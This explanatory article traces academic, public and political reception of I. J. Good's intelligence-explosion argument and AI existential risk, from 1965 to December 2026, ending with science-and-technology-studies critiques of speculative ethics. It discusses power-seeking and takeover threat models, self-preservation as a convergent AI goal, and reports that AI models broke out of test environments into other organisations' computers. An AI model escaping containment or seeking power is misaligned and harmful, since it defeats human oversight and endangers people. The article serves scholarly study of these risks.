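# Public and academic reception of the intelligence explosion and AI existential risk

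## The intelligence-explosion argument and the fields that could have examined it

The intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine ability, caused by each generation of artificial intelligence (AI) designing a better one. The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Some who find it plausible also think it could end in human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers call a danger of that size an existential risk. For decades, the idea was discussed mostly by futurists, members of online forums and a few small institutes. Scholars of technology, its ethics and its regulation mostly ignored it, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) guessed in *The Singularity* that its speculative flavour had put academics off.

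Whether scholars were right not to examine the intelligence-explosion argument depends partly on its content. The argument is short, and scholars in different fields know how to check different parts of it.

### Good's argument

Most of Good's paper concerns how a brain might store meaning. The explosion takes up a single paragraph near the start, which runs in steps as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
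2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on down the line.
5. So once the first one exists, an "intelligence explosion" follows and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good stated the other steps but left step 4 for the reader to infer, although the argument depends mostly on it. Step 3 alone would produce one improved machine, not an intelligence explosion.

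Nothing in the list implies that anyone will build the first machine. Good relied on a guess about costs to support that step. He thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human attainments at all, doubling the budget would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea in Good's writing back to 1959. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from three years before the famous paper, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected that spending many times as much would produce the equivalent of a human baby, and that a small percentage more would produce "the baby Newton and better". Its builders could teach this machine its own construction and ask it for a larger and more economical successor. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He allowed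 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

By 1965 Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century. Both dates passed without one. This counts against his forecasting but not against the five steps, which describe only what follows if such a machine exists.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to say which part of it was wrong. He used three grades. "AI", in his usage, is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

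1. Before long there will be AI, unless something prevents it.
2. Soon after AI there will be AI+, unless something prevents it.
3. Soon after AI+ there will be AI++, unless something prevents it.
4. So, before too long, there will be AI++, unless something prevents it.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a far looser timetable than Good's. He called the things that might prevent each step "defeaters", but counted only those that stop intelligent systems from using a capacity they already have to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. If he had counted anything that might prevent an explosion, the conclusion would have been empty.

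For the first premise he offered two supports. The brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. Also, evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers who have some should manage it faster. The second premise rests on the thought that engineers will probably reach human-level AI by a method they can extend, such as machine learning, and will then extend it. (Biological reproduction also makes human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to turn it up.)

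The third premise makes explicit the step that Good left unwritten. If each system that is significantly more intelligent than its maker can make a successor that is significantly more intelligent again, enough repetitions lead to AI++. This depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought this was the most crucial assumption in the argument, and it is the natural target for anyone who doubts that intelligence would keep growing this way.

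The intelligence-explosion argument can be made without assuming that intelligence is one measurable thing. Chalmers restated it for any ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, as long as improving it also improves other abilities that people care about. Whether it does must be judged separately for each of those abilities, and Chalmers found it more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

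How fast all this goes depends on how long each generation takes. Suppose the first design takes two years, and every new machine works twice as fast as its maker. The second design takes one year, the third six months, the fourth three months. After *n* designs the elapsed time in years is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 2/2^(n−1) = 4 − 4/2^n

which never reaches four, however large *n* becomes. Endless generations fit into four years. If each machine is also 10 percent more intelligent than the last, as in Chalmers's own illustration, intelligence passes any level one cares to name before the four years are up. Physics rules out the literal infinity, as he acknowledged. On this schedule the tenth design would arrive about a day and a half before the four-year mark and the twentieth about two minutes before it, and no workshop could keep up.

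If every design instead takes two years, four years yield two generations and a machine 21 percent more intelligent than the first. A hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, or 98 years. Intelligence still grows, like savings at compound interest, but there is no explosion. If the gains also shrink, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence levels off at about the level that constant 10 percent gains reach in four years, no matter how many generations follow.

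*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a loop that runs through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware together. An intelligence explosion does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. The paper also separates three claims that people tend to merge: that AI can help with AI research, that better AI then helps more, and that the process can keep itself going with little human direction. There is now plenty of evidence that AI helps with research, but it does not establish that the process can sustain itself.

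### What existential risk adds

Both Good and Chalmers thought an intelligence explosion could help or harm humanity. Good opened his paper by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth £100 billion to the world. Good suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative. Chalmers listed an end to disease and poverty among the possible results of an explosion, along with an end to the human race.

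The step from an intelligence explosion to existential risk requires at least two more claims, one about what the system would aim at and one about whether people could stop it. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reduced the usual case to two premises in order to attack it, and Häggström (2021) defends it in that form in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. This thesis is usually paired with another, the instrumental convergence thesis. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) explains it as the claim that very different final goals share sub-goals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources,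 because these help achieve almost any goal. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that uses up the world for material.

Müller and Cannon object that the word "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. Superintelligence covers every human cognitive ability, including ethical reasoning, whereas the claim about goals concerns only skill at getting whatever one wants. A system with the full range of abilities could ask itself whether paperclips are worth having. Häggström replies that it could ask this and still not change its mind, because it would compare goals only by the number of paperclips they produce, and a new goal would nearly always produce fewer. The reply is convincing for a system that has one fixed goal and judges everything by it, but it leaves open whether the systems people actually build are like that. Häggström also grants that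 if there is an objective morality, some of the argument remains unsettled.

A reader can therefore accept every step of the growth argument, side with Müller and Cannon, and expect no catastrophe. The opposite combination is also open. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), argued for existential risk without an intelligence explosion among his premises. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out six of them:

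1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful systems that plan and act.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to give them suitable goals than to make them look attractive to deploy.
4. Some systems with unsuitable goals will seek power over people.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss would be an existential catastrophe.

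Machines that design machines appear nowhere in the list.

Thorstad's objection to this argument does not depend on growth either. He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other aims. The argument requires that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which does not follow from power being useful to them. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish that they would.

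In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) do not even assume a machine that seeks power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and customers. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Humanity could then permanently lose its influence through steady progress, without a jump in AI ability or a plot. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and treats them as a new class alongside the older stories of sudden takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even a large acceleration would not by itself be a route to catastrophe, and that people can lack adequate control of a system that is not accelerating at all.

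### The fields and their standards

Good defended his speculation, writing that the share of speculation needs to be highest in the early stages of any endeavour. The people who might have taken up his argument differ considerably in how much speculation they tolerate.

The future-oriented communities, a label for several groups with overlapping membership, are the most tolerant. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities, futurists try to work out where long trends lead, rationalists discuss online how to reason better, and effective altruists look for ways to do the most good for a given effort. There are also institutes that study existential risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2005 and has since closed, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. These groups and institutes usually focus on the long-run future and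 rare, very large dangers. In good work there, people state their premises explicitly, put a probability on each where they can, and follow the result even when it is strange.

Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) study how people make, use and fight over science and technology. They observe work in laboratories, interview engineers and read archives. They admire close accounts of particular cases, especially those showing that an outcome that now looks inevitable could have been different. Most of them reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. I. J. Good treated machine design as something that happens inside a single clever mind, whereas STS scholars have spent decades watching how design is done in practice.

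Technology assessment is more closely tied to government. Its practitioners estimate the likely effects of new technologies and test the claims that promoters make for them, often for a parliament. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from the early 1970s until 1995, and the German Bundestag still has a comparable office. A good assessment states its uncertainties, lays out several options, and is useful to legislators who disagree. A forecast like Good's date of 1978 is the kind of claim such an office examines.

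Researchers in responsible innovation try to bring social values into a technology while engineers are still developing it. They organise public discussions or place social scientists in research teams, and they judge the result by whether the people the technology would affect had a say early enough to change it. An intelligence explosion on the halving timetable would leave those people almost no time to change the technology.

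AI ethicists work on the moral and social problems of AI, chiefly those of existing systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* divides the subject into ten main debates, including privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias and the moral status of machines. Superintelligence and existential risk together make up one of the ten. The entry's 2020 version already had a section on the "singularity", an older and looser name for the intelligence explosion, so the field recognized the topic, though as a marginal one. Philosophers in the field value careful argument from principle, while its computer scientists and social scientists value evidence of harm to identifiable people, such as a measured difference in error rates between groups.

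Policy researchers, who work in universities, think tanks and government departments, ask what a particular authority could do about a problem, what it would cost and who would resist it. They value good data, comparison with earlier regulation, and recommendations that someone in office could carry out within a few years. Good touched on their field in 1962, when he proposed that there should eventually be only one of his machines, controlled by the United Nations.

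### Four things that "ignored" can mean

A scholar who has written nothing about the intelligence explosion may never have encountered the argument. I. J. Good thought B. V. Bowden was an example. In August 1962, Bowden said on British television that a machine as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. That objection holds only if machine intelligence stops at the human level, though Bowden may have been joking.

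Other scholars know the argument and decline to discuss it. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, complained that critics were attacking the legitimacy of the debate instead of answering arguments, and gave "Rapture of the Nerds" as an example of the tone. Eden was writing for policy makers on behalf of a think tank that wanted the debate to go ahead, so the complaint comes from an interested party. A scholar may also have a considered reason to decline, such as thinking that serious discussion makes a remote possibility seem more credible than it is.

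Some scholars examined the arguments and rejected them. Müller and Cannon analyzed the case for existential risk and concluded that it fails, and Thorstad did the same with the argument from power-seeking. In 2013 Eden and several co-editors published a volume of essays on the singularity that included a separate part for critics and followed each essay with a short rebuttal. People who believe in the explosion may find such work wrong-headed, but it does not count as neglect.

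Finally, a scholar may replace the question with another one. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one such argument. It holds that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, that reducing this frailty is worthwhile in any case, and that practices such as responsible innovation already work on it. It concludes that there is little need to devote much effort to scenarios of superintelligence and takeover. The conclusion is the weak step, because even if a catastrophe requires human frailty, it might be impossible to reduce that frailty enough in time. Someone who reasons this way may be well informed about the intelligence explosion and may even think it possible.

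Counting journal articles cannot distinguish scholars who have never encountered the argument from those who refuse to discuss it, because neither group publishes on it. An interview or an aside in a lecture sometimes can. The same scholar may also respond differently to the claim about growth and the claim about risk.

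## Who took notice of the argument, from 1965 to 2026

Academics mostly ignored Good's 1965 paper. In 2010, Chalmers called it "largely unappreciated at the time". He wrote that later discussion took place mostly outside universities, including at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, a small independent organisation. Chalmers thought the argument should have interested philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, and he called their resistance a shame. His account was an impression, not a count of publications, and he wanted more people to work on the subject. Still, the academic exceptions he listed fit into one footnote: the roboticist Hans Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and Stanford in 2000.

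### Novelists, inventors and a graduate student

The idea reached the public through popular writers. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article and returned to it in an influential essay ten years later. The inventor Ray Kurzweil followed with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Both attached dates: Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the best-known rationalist writer on AI risk, predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021, and afterwards marked the page obsolete. A professor who came across the argument in these years probably met it next to a forecast of this kind, which was a poor introduction to an argument that does not need one. (The computer scientist Bill Joy alarmed a wide readership in 2000 with an essay on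 self-replicating technologies, but that was a different worry.)

Some academics knew the argument without writing about it. Chalmers began thinking about it in the early 1990s as a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory and, "like many", felt he had thought of it himself. In 1996 he defended it on Australian television in a discussion with the AI researchers Rod Brooks and Doug Lenat. Conversations like these don't appear in journals, so more academics must have heard the argument before 2009 than published on it.

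### The AI researchers' panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's charge to the panel mentions Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, so the members must have known of the argument. The 25 members included Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, all prominent in the field. After several months of email and telephone calls, 19 of them met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009.

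The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. But Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, limited the comparison, noting that the biologists had met during a moratorium on a fast-moving technology, whereas AI scientists openly described their own progress as somewhat disappointing.

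The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. They wrote that the panel had reviewed earlier writings on the subject, but the interim report contains no argument against an explosion and no estimate of its probability. AAAI's page about the panel still offers only that report and some slides. The closest thing to a reason is the remark about slow progress, which concerns when human-level AI might arrive, not what would happen afterwards.

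The group on these questions advised scientists to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, to explain why scientists felt comfortable, and to turn attention to shorter-term problems. Some panellists also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" properly and distinguish its possible forms, which would help to estimate how likely it was. Reassuring the public about an event that still needed to be defined was odd. The panel probably saw calming popular alarm as part of its job, and the chairs mentioned Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of the same title.

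*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) uses the panel as an example of "AI Risk Deniers", people who reject any concern about AI risk, including risk from systems already in use. The label is unfair, because the panel spent much of its time on privacy, malicious software and legal liability, and there was broad support for research on checking how complex systems will behave. The panel had also examined the argument about growth, at least briefly, and set it aside.

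### Chalmers and his critics

Chalmers presented his version of the argument at a Singularity Summit in New York in 2009 and then at several universities. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard it at the City University of New York and wrote a scathing account the next day. He thought Chalmers had read too much science fiction, and that talks of this kind give philosophy a bad name. Among the jokes (one concerned Chalmers's hair) were several real objections:

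- Nobody can project growth in computing power into growth in intelligence without understanding what intelligence is.
- Chalmers would not define his three grades of AI.
- He gave no positive reasons for his premises and left it to others to refute them.
- A conclusion that holds unless something prevents it is nearly empty.

The definitions and arguments in the article Chalmers published the following year answer most of these objections, even if his talk did not. He also warned there against extrapolating from hardware, because he thought software was the real obstacle. Pigliucci's doubt about whether anyone can measure intelligence was harder to answer, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett soon raised a version of it.

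Dennett did so in a symposium on the article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Awret (2012) recalls in *Introduction* that he and Chalmers settled on the plan at a party after a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. The commentaries filled two special issues. Chalmers counted 26 contributions, whose writers included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, and one person each from neuroscience, physics, economics, psychology and a few other fields. He listed nobody from law, public policy, or the history or sociology of technology.

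Chalmers counted about four of the 26 articles as endorsing the claim that an explosion is likely, and about eleven more as leaning that way or discussing it sympathetically. He counted three as mildly sceptical and about seven as wholly sceptical. Awret had solicited commentaries from known enthusiasts, including Kurzweil, so the tally is no guide to what academics in general believed.

Some contributors attacked the first premise, that there will be human-level AI. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that the brain does not compute. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on a body and an environment, and Chalmers replied that builders could supply both. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can never turn itself into a machine of a strictly more powerful class. Chalmers answered that intelligence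 differs from computational class. If people are ordinary computers, he argued, then so are mice, yet Einstein was far more intelligent than a mouse, and there is no reason to think he was near the upper limit of intelligence.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, disputed the growth step, arguing that the series approaches a limit if each improvement is much smaller than the last. Chalmers pointed out that his own definitions require every generation to exceed the previous one by at least some fixed amount, which rules out such a series. This is logically correct, but it leaves open whether each generation would actually improve by that much, and Chalmers conceded that McDermott could doubt it.

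Chalmers complained that four of the seven wholehearted sceptics, including the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, had not really engaged with his arguments. But according to Awret's summary, Aleksander held that rising intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design, which would directly attack Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter. He noted that average scores on intelligence tests already rise by about three points a decade and that cultures improve as well, so people would eventually reach superintelligence without machines. Chalmers calculated that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person.

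McDermott and Dennett also thought there were better things to discuss. McDermott was more worried about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Dennett about dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that if there is even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people (his own guess) should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment.

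### From *Superintelligence* to the European Parliament

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014, reached readers whom Good and Chalmers had not. The book discusses how fast an explosion might go, but much of it is about what goals a superintelligent system would have and how anyone could control it. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that summer and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates also recommended it, and Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student in science and technology policy, gave it a serious review in an academic journal. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. Many AI researchers signed it.

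Others in the field were not persuaded. Andrew Ng, who had been on the AAAI panel, said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Yampolskiy, who firmly disagrees with the sceptics, collected their terms, including "technopanic", "crypto-religious" and "nerd Apocalypse". By 2021 he could also list AI safety centres at several leading universities. The book did not prompt all of them, since the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were founded before it was published.

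The public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 widened the audience again. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a second letter, asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The letter raised concerns about propaganda and job losses, as well as the possibility that nonhuman minds might one day replace people. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but the laboratories did not pause.

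On 30 May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the two most-cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Horvitz and Selman signed 14 years after reporting their panel's scepticism about loss of control. Chalmers, Kurzweil and Dennett also signed.

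The signatories did not necessarily accept Good's argument. The sentence mentions neither superintelligence nor self-improvement, and someone worried only about terrorists using AI to design a virus could have signed it. According to the short text published with it, people still found it hard to speak up about extreme risks. Doing so must have been easier after May 2023, at least for anyone who could point to the list of signatories.

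Within days, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, wrote that his government was looking at the statement very carefully. On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the one-sentence statement to the European Parliament in her annual State of the Union address. She repeated its claim about risk, but the statement included nothing about machines designing better machines.

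The claim about growth entered the mainstream differently, as a research topic. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that ICML 2026, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, scheduled a workshop on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the research behind its own more capable successors. Scheduling a workshop does not endorse the ideas discussed there, but it is a change from 2009, when the AAAI panel grouped this subject with popular fears. AAAI's own approach had also changed somewhat by then. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) describes a video discussion, linked to the association's new report on the field, in which Horvitz and two other experts discussed artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks.

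### September to December 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into other organisations' computers. In July more than 1,100 staff at the AI companies had already asked the US government to support ways to "deliberately pace" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him publicly. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what its developers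 intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

Coxon's post drew over 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for a post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and about one million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. To explain the difference, Lichtenberg points to public anger about data centres, which had become majority opposition early in 2026, and to repetition, which can make a claim seem more plausible. He does not think Coxon had a better argument. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence for or against Coxon's claims.

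Lichtenberg perhaps underrates what Coxon wrote. Leike's best-known line was about a company putting products ahead of safety, whereas Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Senior colleagues then agreed with him in writing.

Critics suspected a sales pitch, because a product that might end the world would have to be powerful, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, which largely clears him of that suspicion, but not the colleagues who stayed. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away.

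Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the best-known bill five days before Coxon resigned, so his resignation did not prompt it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, justified the bill mainly by the summer's escapes. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has set rules, and up to 20 years in prison for offenders. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first half of that definition describes something far less capable than Chalmers's superintelligence and close to what he called simply "AI".

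The bill also forbids systems with any of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which is step 3 of Good's argument. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, and that today's models already have the trait by the sponsors' own description. The second objection is serious for anyone who wants to ban an intelligence explosion but keep existing AI.

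In early November Casar proposed something narrower, posting "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). A day earlier METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in the research. Casar told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against self-improvement might win some Republican votes.

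A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, already had one Republican sponsor. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, the bill would have a federal centre track how well AI systems do AI research on their own. Federal evaluators could also ask companies how much of that research no human reviews.

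President Donald Trump has also taken notice of superintelligence, and wants to reach it first. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and attacked a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he uses the word in place of "artificial intelligence", which sounds fake to him, so he may not have been referring to what Good and Chalmers described.

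Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, spoke to the same assembly a few hours later and asked for a single set of global principles. He was more specific on 30 November, when he told the Liaison Committee of the House of Commons that there was a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI improves itself "without human direction", according to Self (2026) in *Burnham*. His central demand was a principle that humans must always retain control, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The day before the hearing, the government's own AI Security Institute had written to him that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. Burnham thus connected the claim about self-improvement to the claim about control, which von der Leyen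 had not done three years earlier.

### Where "largely ignored" still holds

Philosophers largely ignored the argument until 2010. It has since become a recognised topic, though few philosophers specialise in it. Chalmers's article has 427 citations in one index. By 2018–19 the University of Notre Dame was teaching the argument in a philosophy course, with slides that mistakenly credit it to "LJ Good" and date it to 1957. Thorstad has criticised the growth claim in *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal, but the only philosophers he names there as defending it at length are Chalmers and Bostrom.

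AI researchers took notice of the argument from 2008 onwards. Their professional body considered it and rejected it, though its reasoning was thin. From about 2015 researchers disagreed about the argument publicly. By 2025 they were divided partly by workplace, and the academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed doubted explosive growth more than staff at the leading companies did.

Governments, with few exceptions, ignored the risk of extinction from AI until 2023, and they ignored AI that improves itself until 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. As of early December 2026, neither his bill nor a ban on self-improvement was law, so the change so far is in what politicians discuss.

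The phrase fits social scientists best, and has fit them for the longest time. None of them sat on the AAAI panel, and Hanson was the only economist in the symposium. Some have since written about the wider debate, but they usually ask a different question. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether artificial general intelligence will transform society are really disagreeing about the history and future of technological change, not about the machines. Someone who takes that view has reason to study the people making the forecasts and may never ask whether step 4 of Good's argument is true.

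## Science and technology studies: objections to speculative futures

STS scholars can give reasons not to discuss step 4 of Good's argument that do not depend on whether it is true. They developed many of these reasons in the 2000s during debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. Its boldest promoters predicted an end to ageing, abundance for everyone and machines that could read thoughts. Ethicists began to discuss whether people would have a right to anti-ageing treatments, and some of their colleagues thought this was a waste of ethicists' expertise.

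### From "if" to "then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, gave the complaint its best-known form. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, described a mistake that goes in steps:

1. A writer suggests that some technology might one day be possible.
2. The writer describes what would follow from it, and the consequence is enormous.
3. Readers start treating the consequence as something that is on its way and calls for a response now. The "if" has dropped out.
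4. People spend moral attention on this future. Attention is scarce, so technologies that already exist get less of it.

Nordmann called the result "speculative ethics". In his starkest example, if doctors could halt ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He accepted that claim, but objected to shortening it to say that anyone who doubts today that research can deliver immortality is already complicit in murder. He thought opponents of such technologies made the same mistake, because people who condemn immortality as an outrage also assume that it is coming.

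Plotting a trend can make a conditional claim about the future look unconditional. In 2002, paralysed patients with implanted electrodes could send a computer 2 bits a minute, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. According to the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces, a similar rate of progress might bring communication at the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann answered that no existing trend led from spelling by concentration to transmitting thoughts, and that nobody had settled whether a thought is located in one person's brain at all. He was equally unimpressed by the plots of accelerating progress that Kurzweil had popularised, which extend the computer industry's record to all of technology. He wrote that academic historians of technology appeared simply to ignore these plots, and he thought a public rebuttal would be helpful.

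Nordmann also objected to some writers shifting the burden of proof. People who want action on global warming have to produce evidence of the threat. Bostrom, by contrast, had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well turn out false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann read this as a claim that anything that can't be ruled out deserves to be taken seriously. He compared the reasoning to that of creationists who want their doctrine taught because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. He also distinguished what the laws of nature allow from what people can actually build, and thought that visionaries routinely inferred the second from the first.

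Nordmann accepted thought experiments as long as nobody mistook them for foresight. He thought a philosopher could imagine choosing a new body to find out what people value, much as Descartes imagined an evil demon. He also argued that people cannot coherently imagine themselves as something other than they are, but this objection concerns enhanced humans and has little bearing on machines.

Good's five steps don't make the mistake Nordmann describes, because the "if" remains in place throughout. Chalmers was more careful still and included "unless something prevents it" in every line. But Good's opening assertion, that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, is a very clear case of dropping the "if". Nordmann's objection therefore applies to how people use the argument and doesn't affect whether step 4 is true.

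### Whether ethicists can afford to speculate

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the focus on speculation was a distraction. Roache argued that a rule against overly speculative scenarios would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. In Roache's view, ethicists and scientists should work on whatever does most to secure what is valuable, which sometimes means preparing for a very unlikely event because its outcome would be so severe. Roache also pointed out that Nordmann had not attributed the line about complicity in murder to anyone.

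A year later, Nordmann returned to the subject with Arie Rip, an STS scholar at the University of Twente. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) cited Roache among those who want reflection to begin as early as possible, on the grounds that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this argument ignores what the same ethicists would otherwise have worked on. Their example was that ethicists were worrying about mind-reading devices while few of them looked at deep-brain stimulation, which was already helping patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter moods and even personalities. AI ethicists later made a similar objection, that speculation about future AI distracts from the people AI already harms.

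Roache's rule is right in principle, but nobody can apply it without some idea of the odds. If an event would kill eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-thousand chance amounts to eight million. An ethicist might leave the first risk to a few specialists and drop most other work for the second, but nobody can measure which probability is closer to the truth for an intelligence explosion. A critic can fairly add that a big enough catastrophe would outweigh other concerns in this sort of comparison at almost any odds.

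The remedy for made-up odds is to examine the possibility more closely. Nordmann and Rip themselves asked for "reality checks" and discussion of the quality of promises, and complained that hardly any institution had an incentive to provide them. Someone has to examine a speculative claim to find out whether it deserves attention, and on this point the two sides were closer than their tone suggests.

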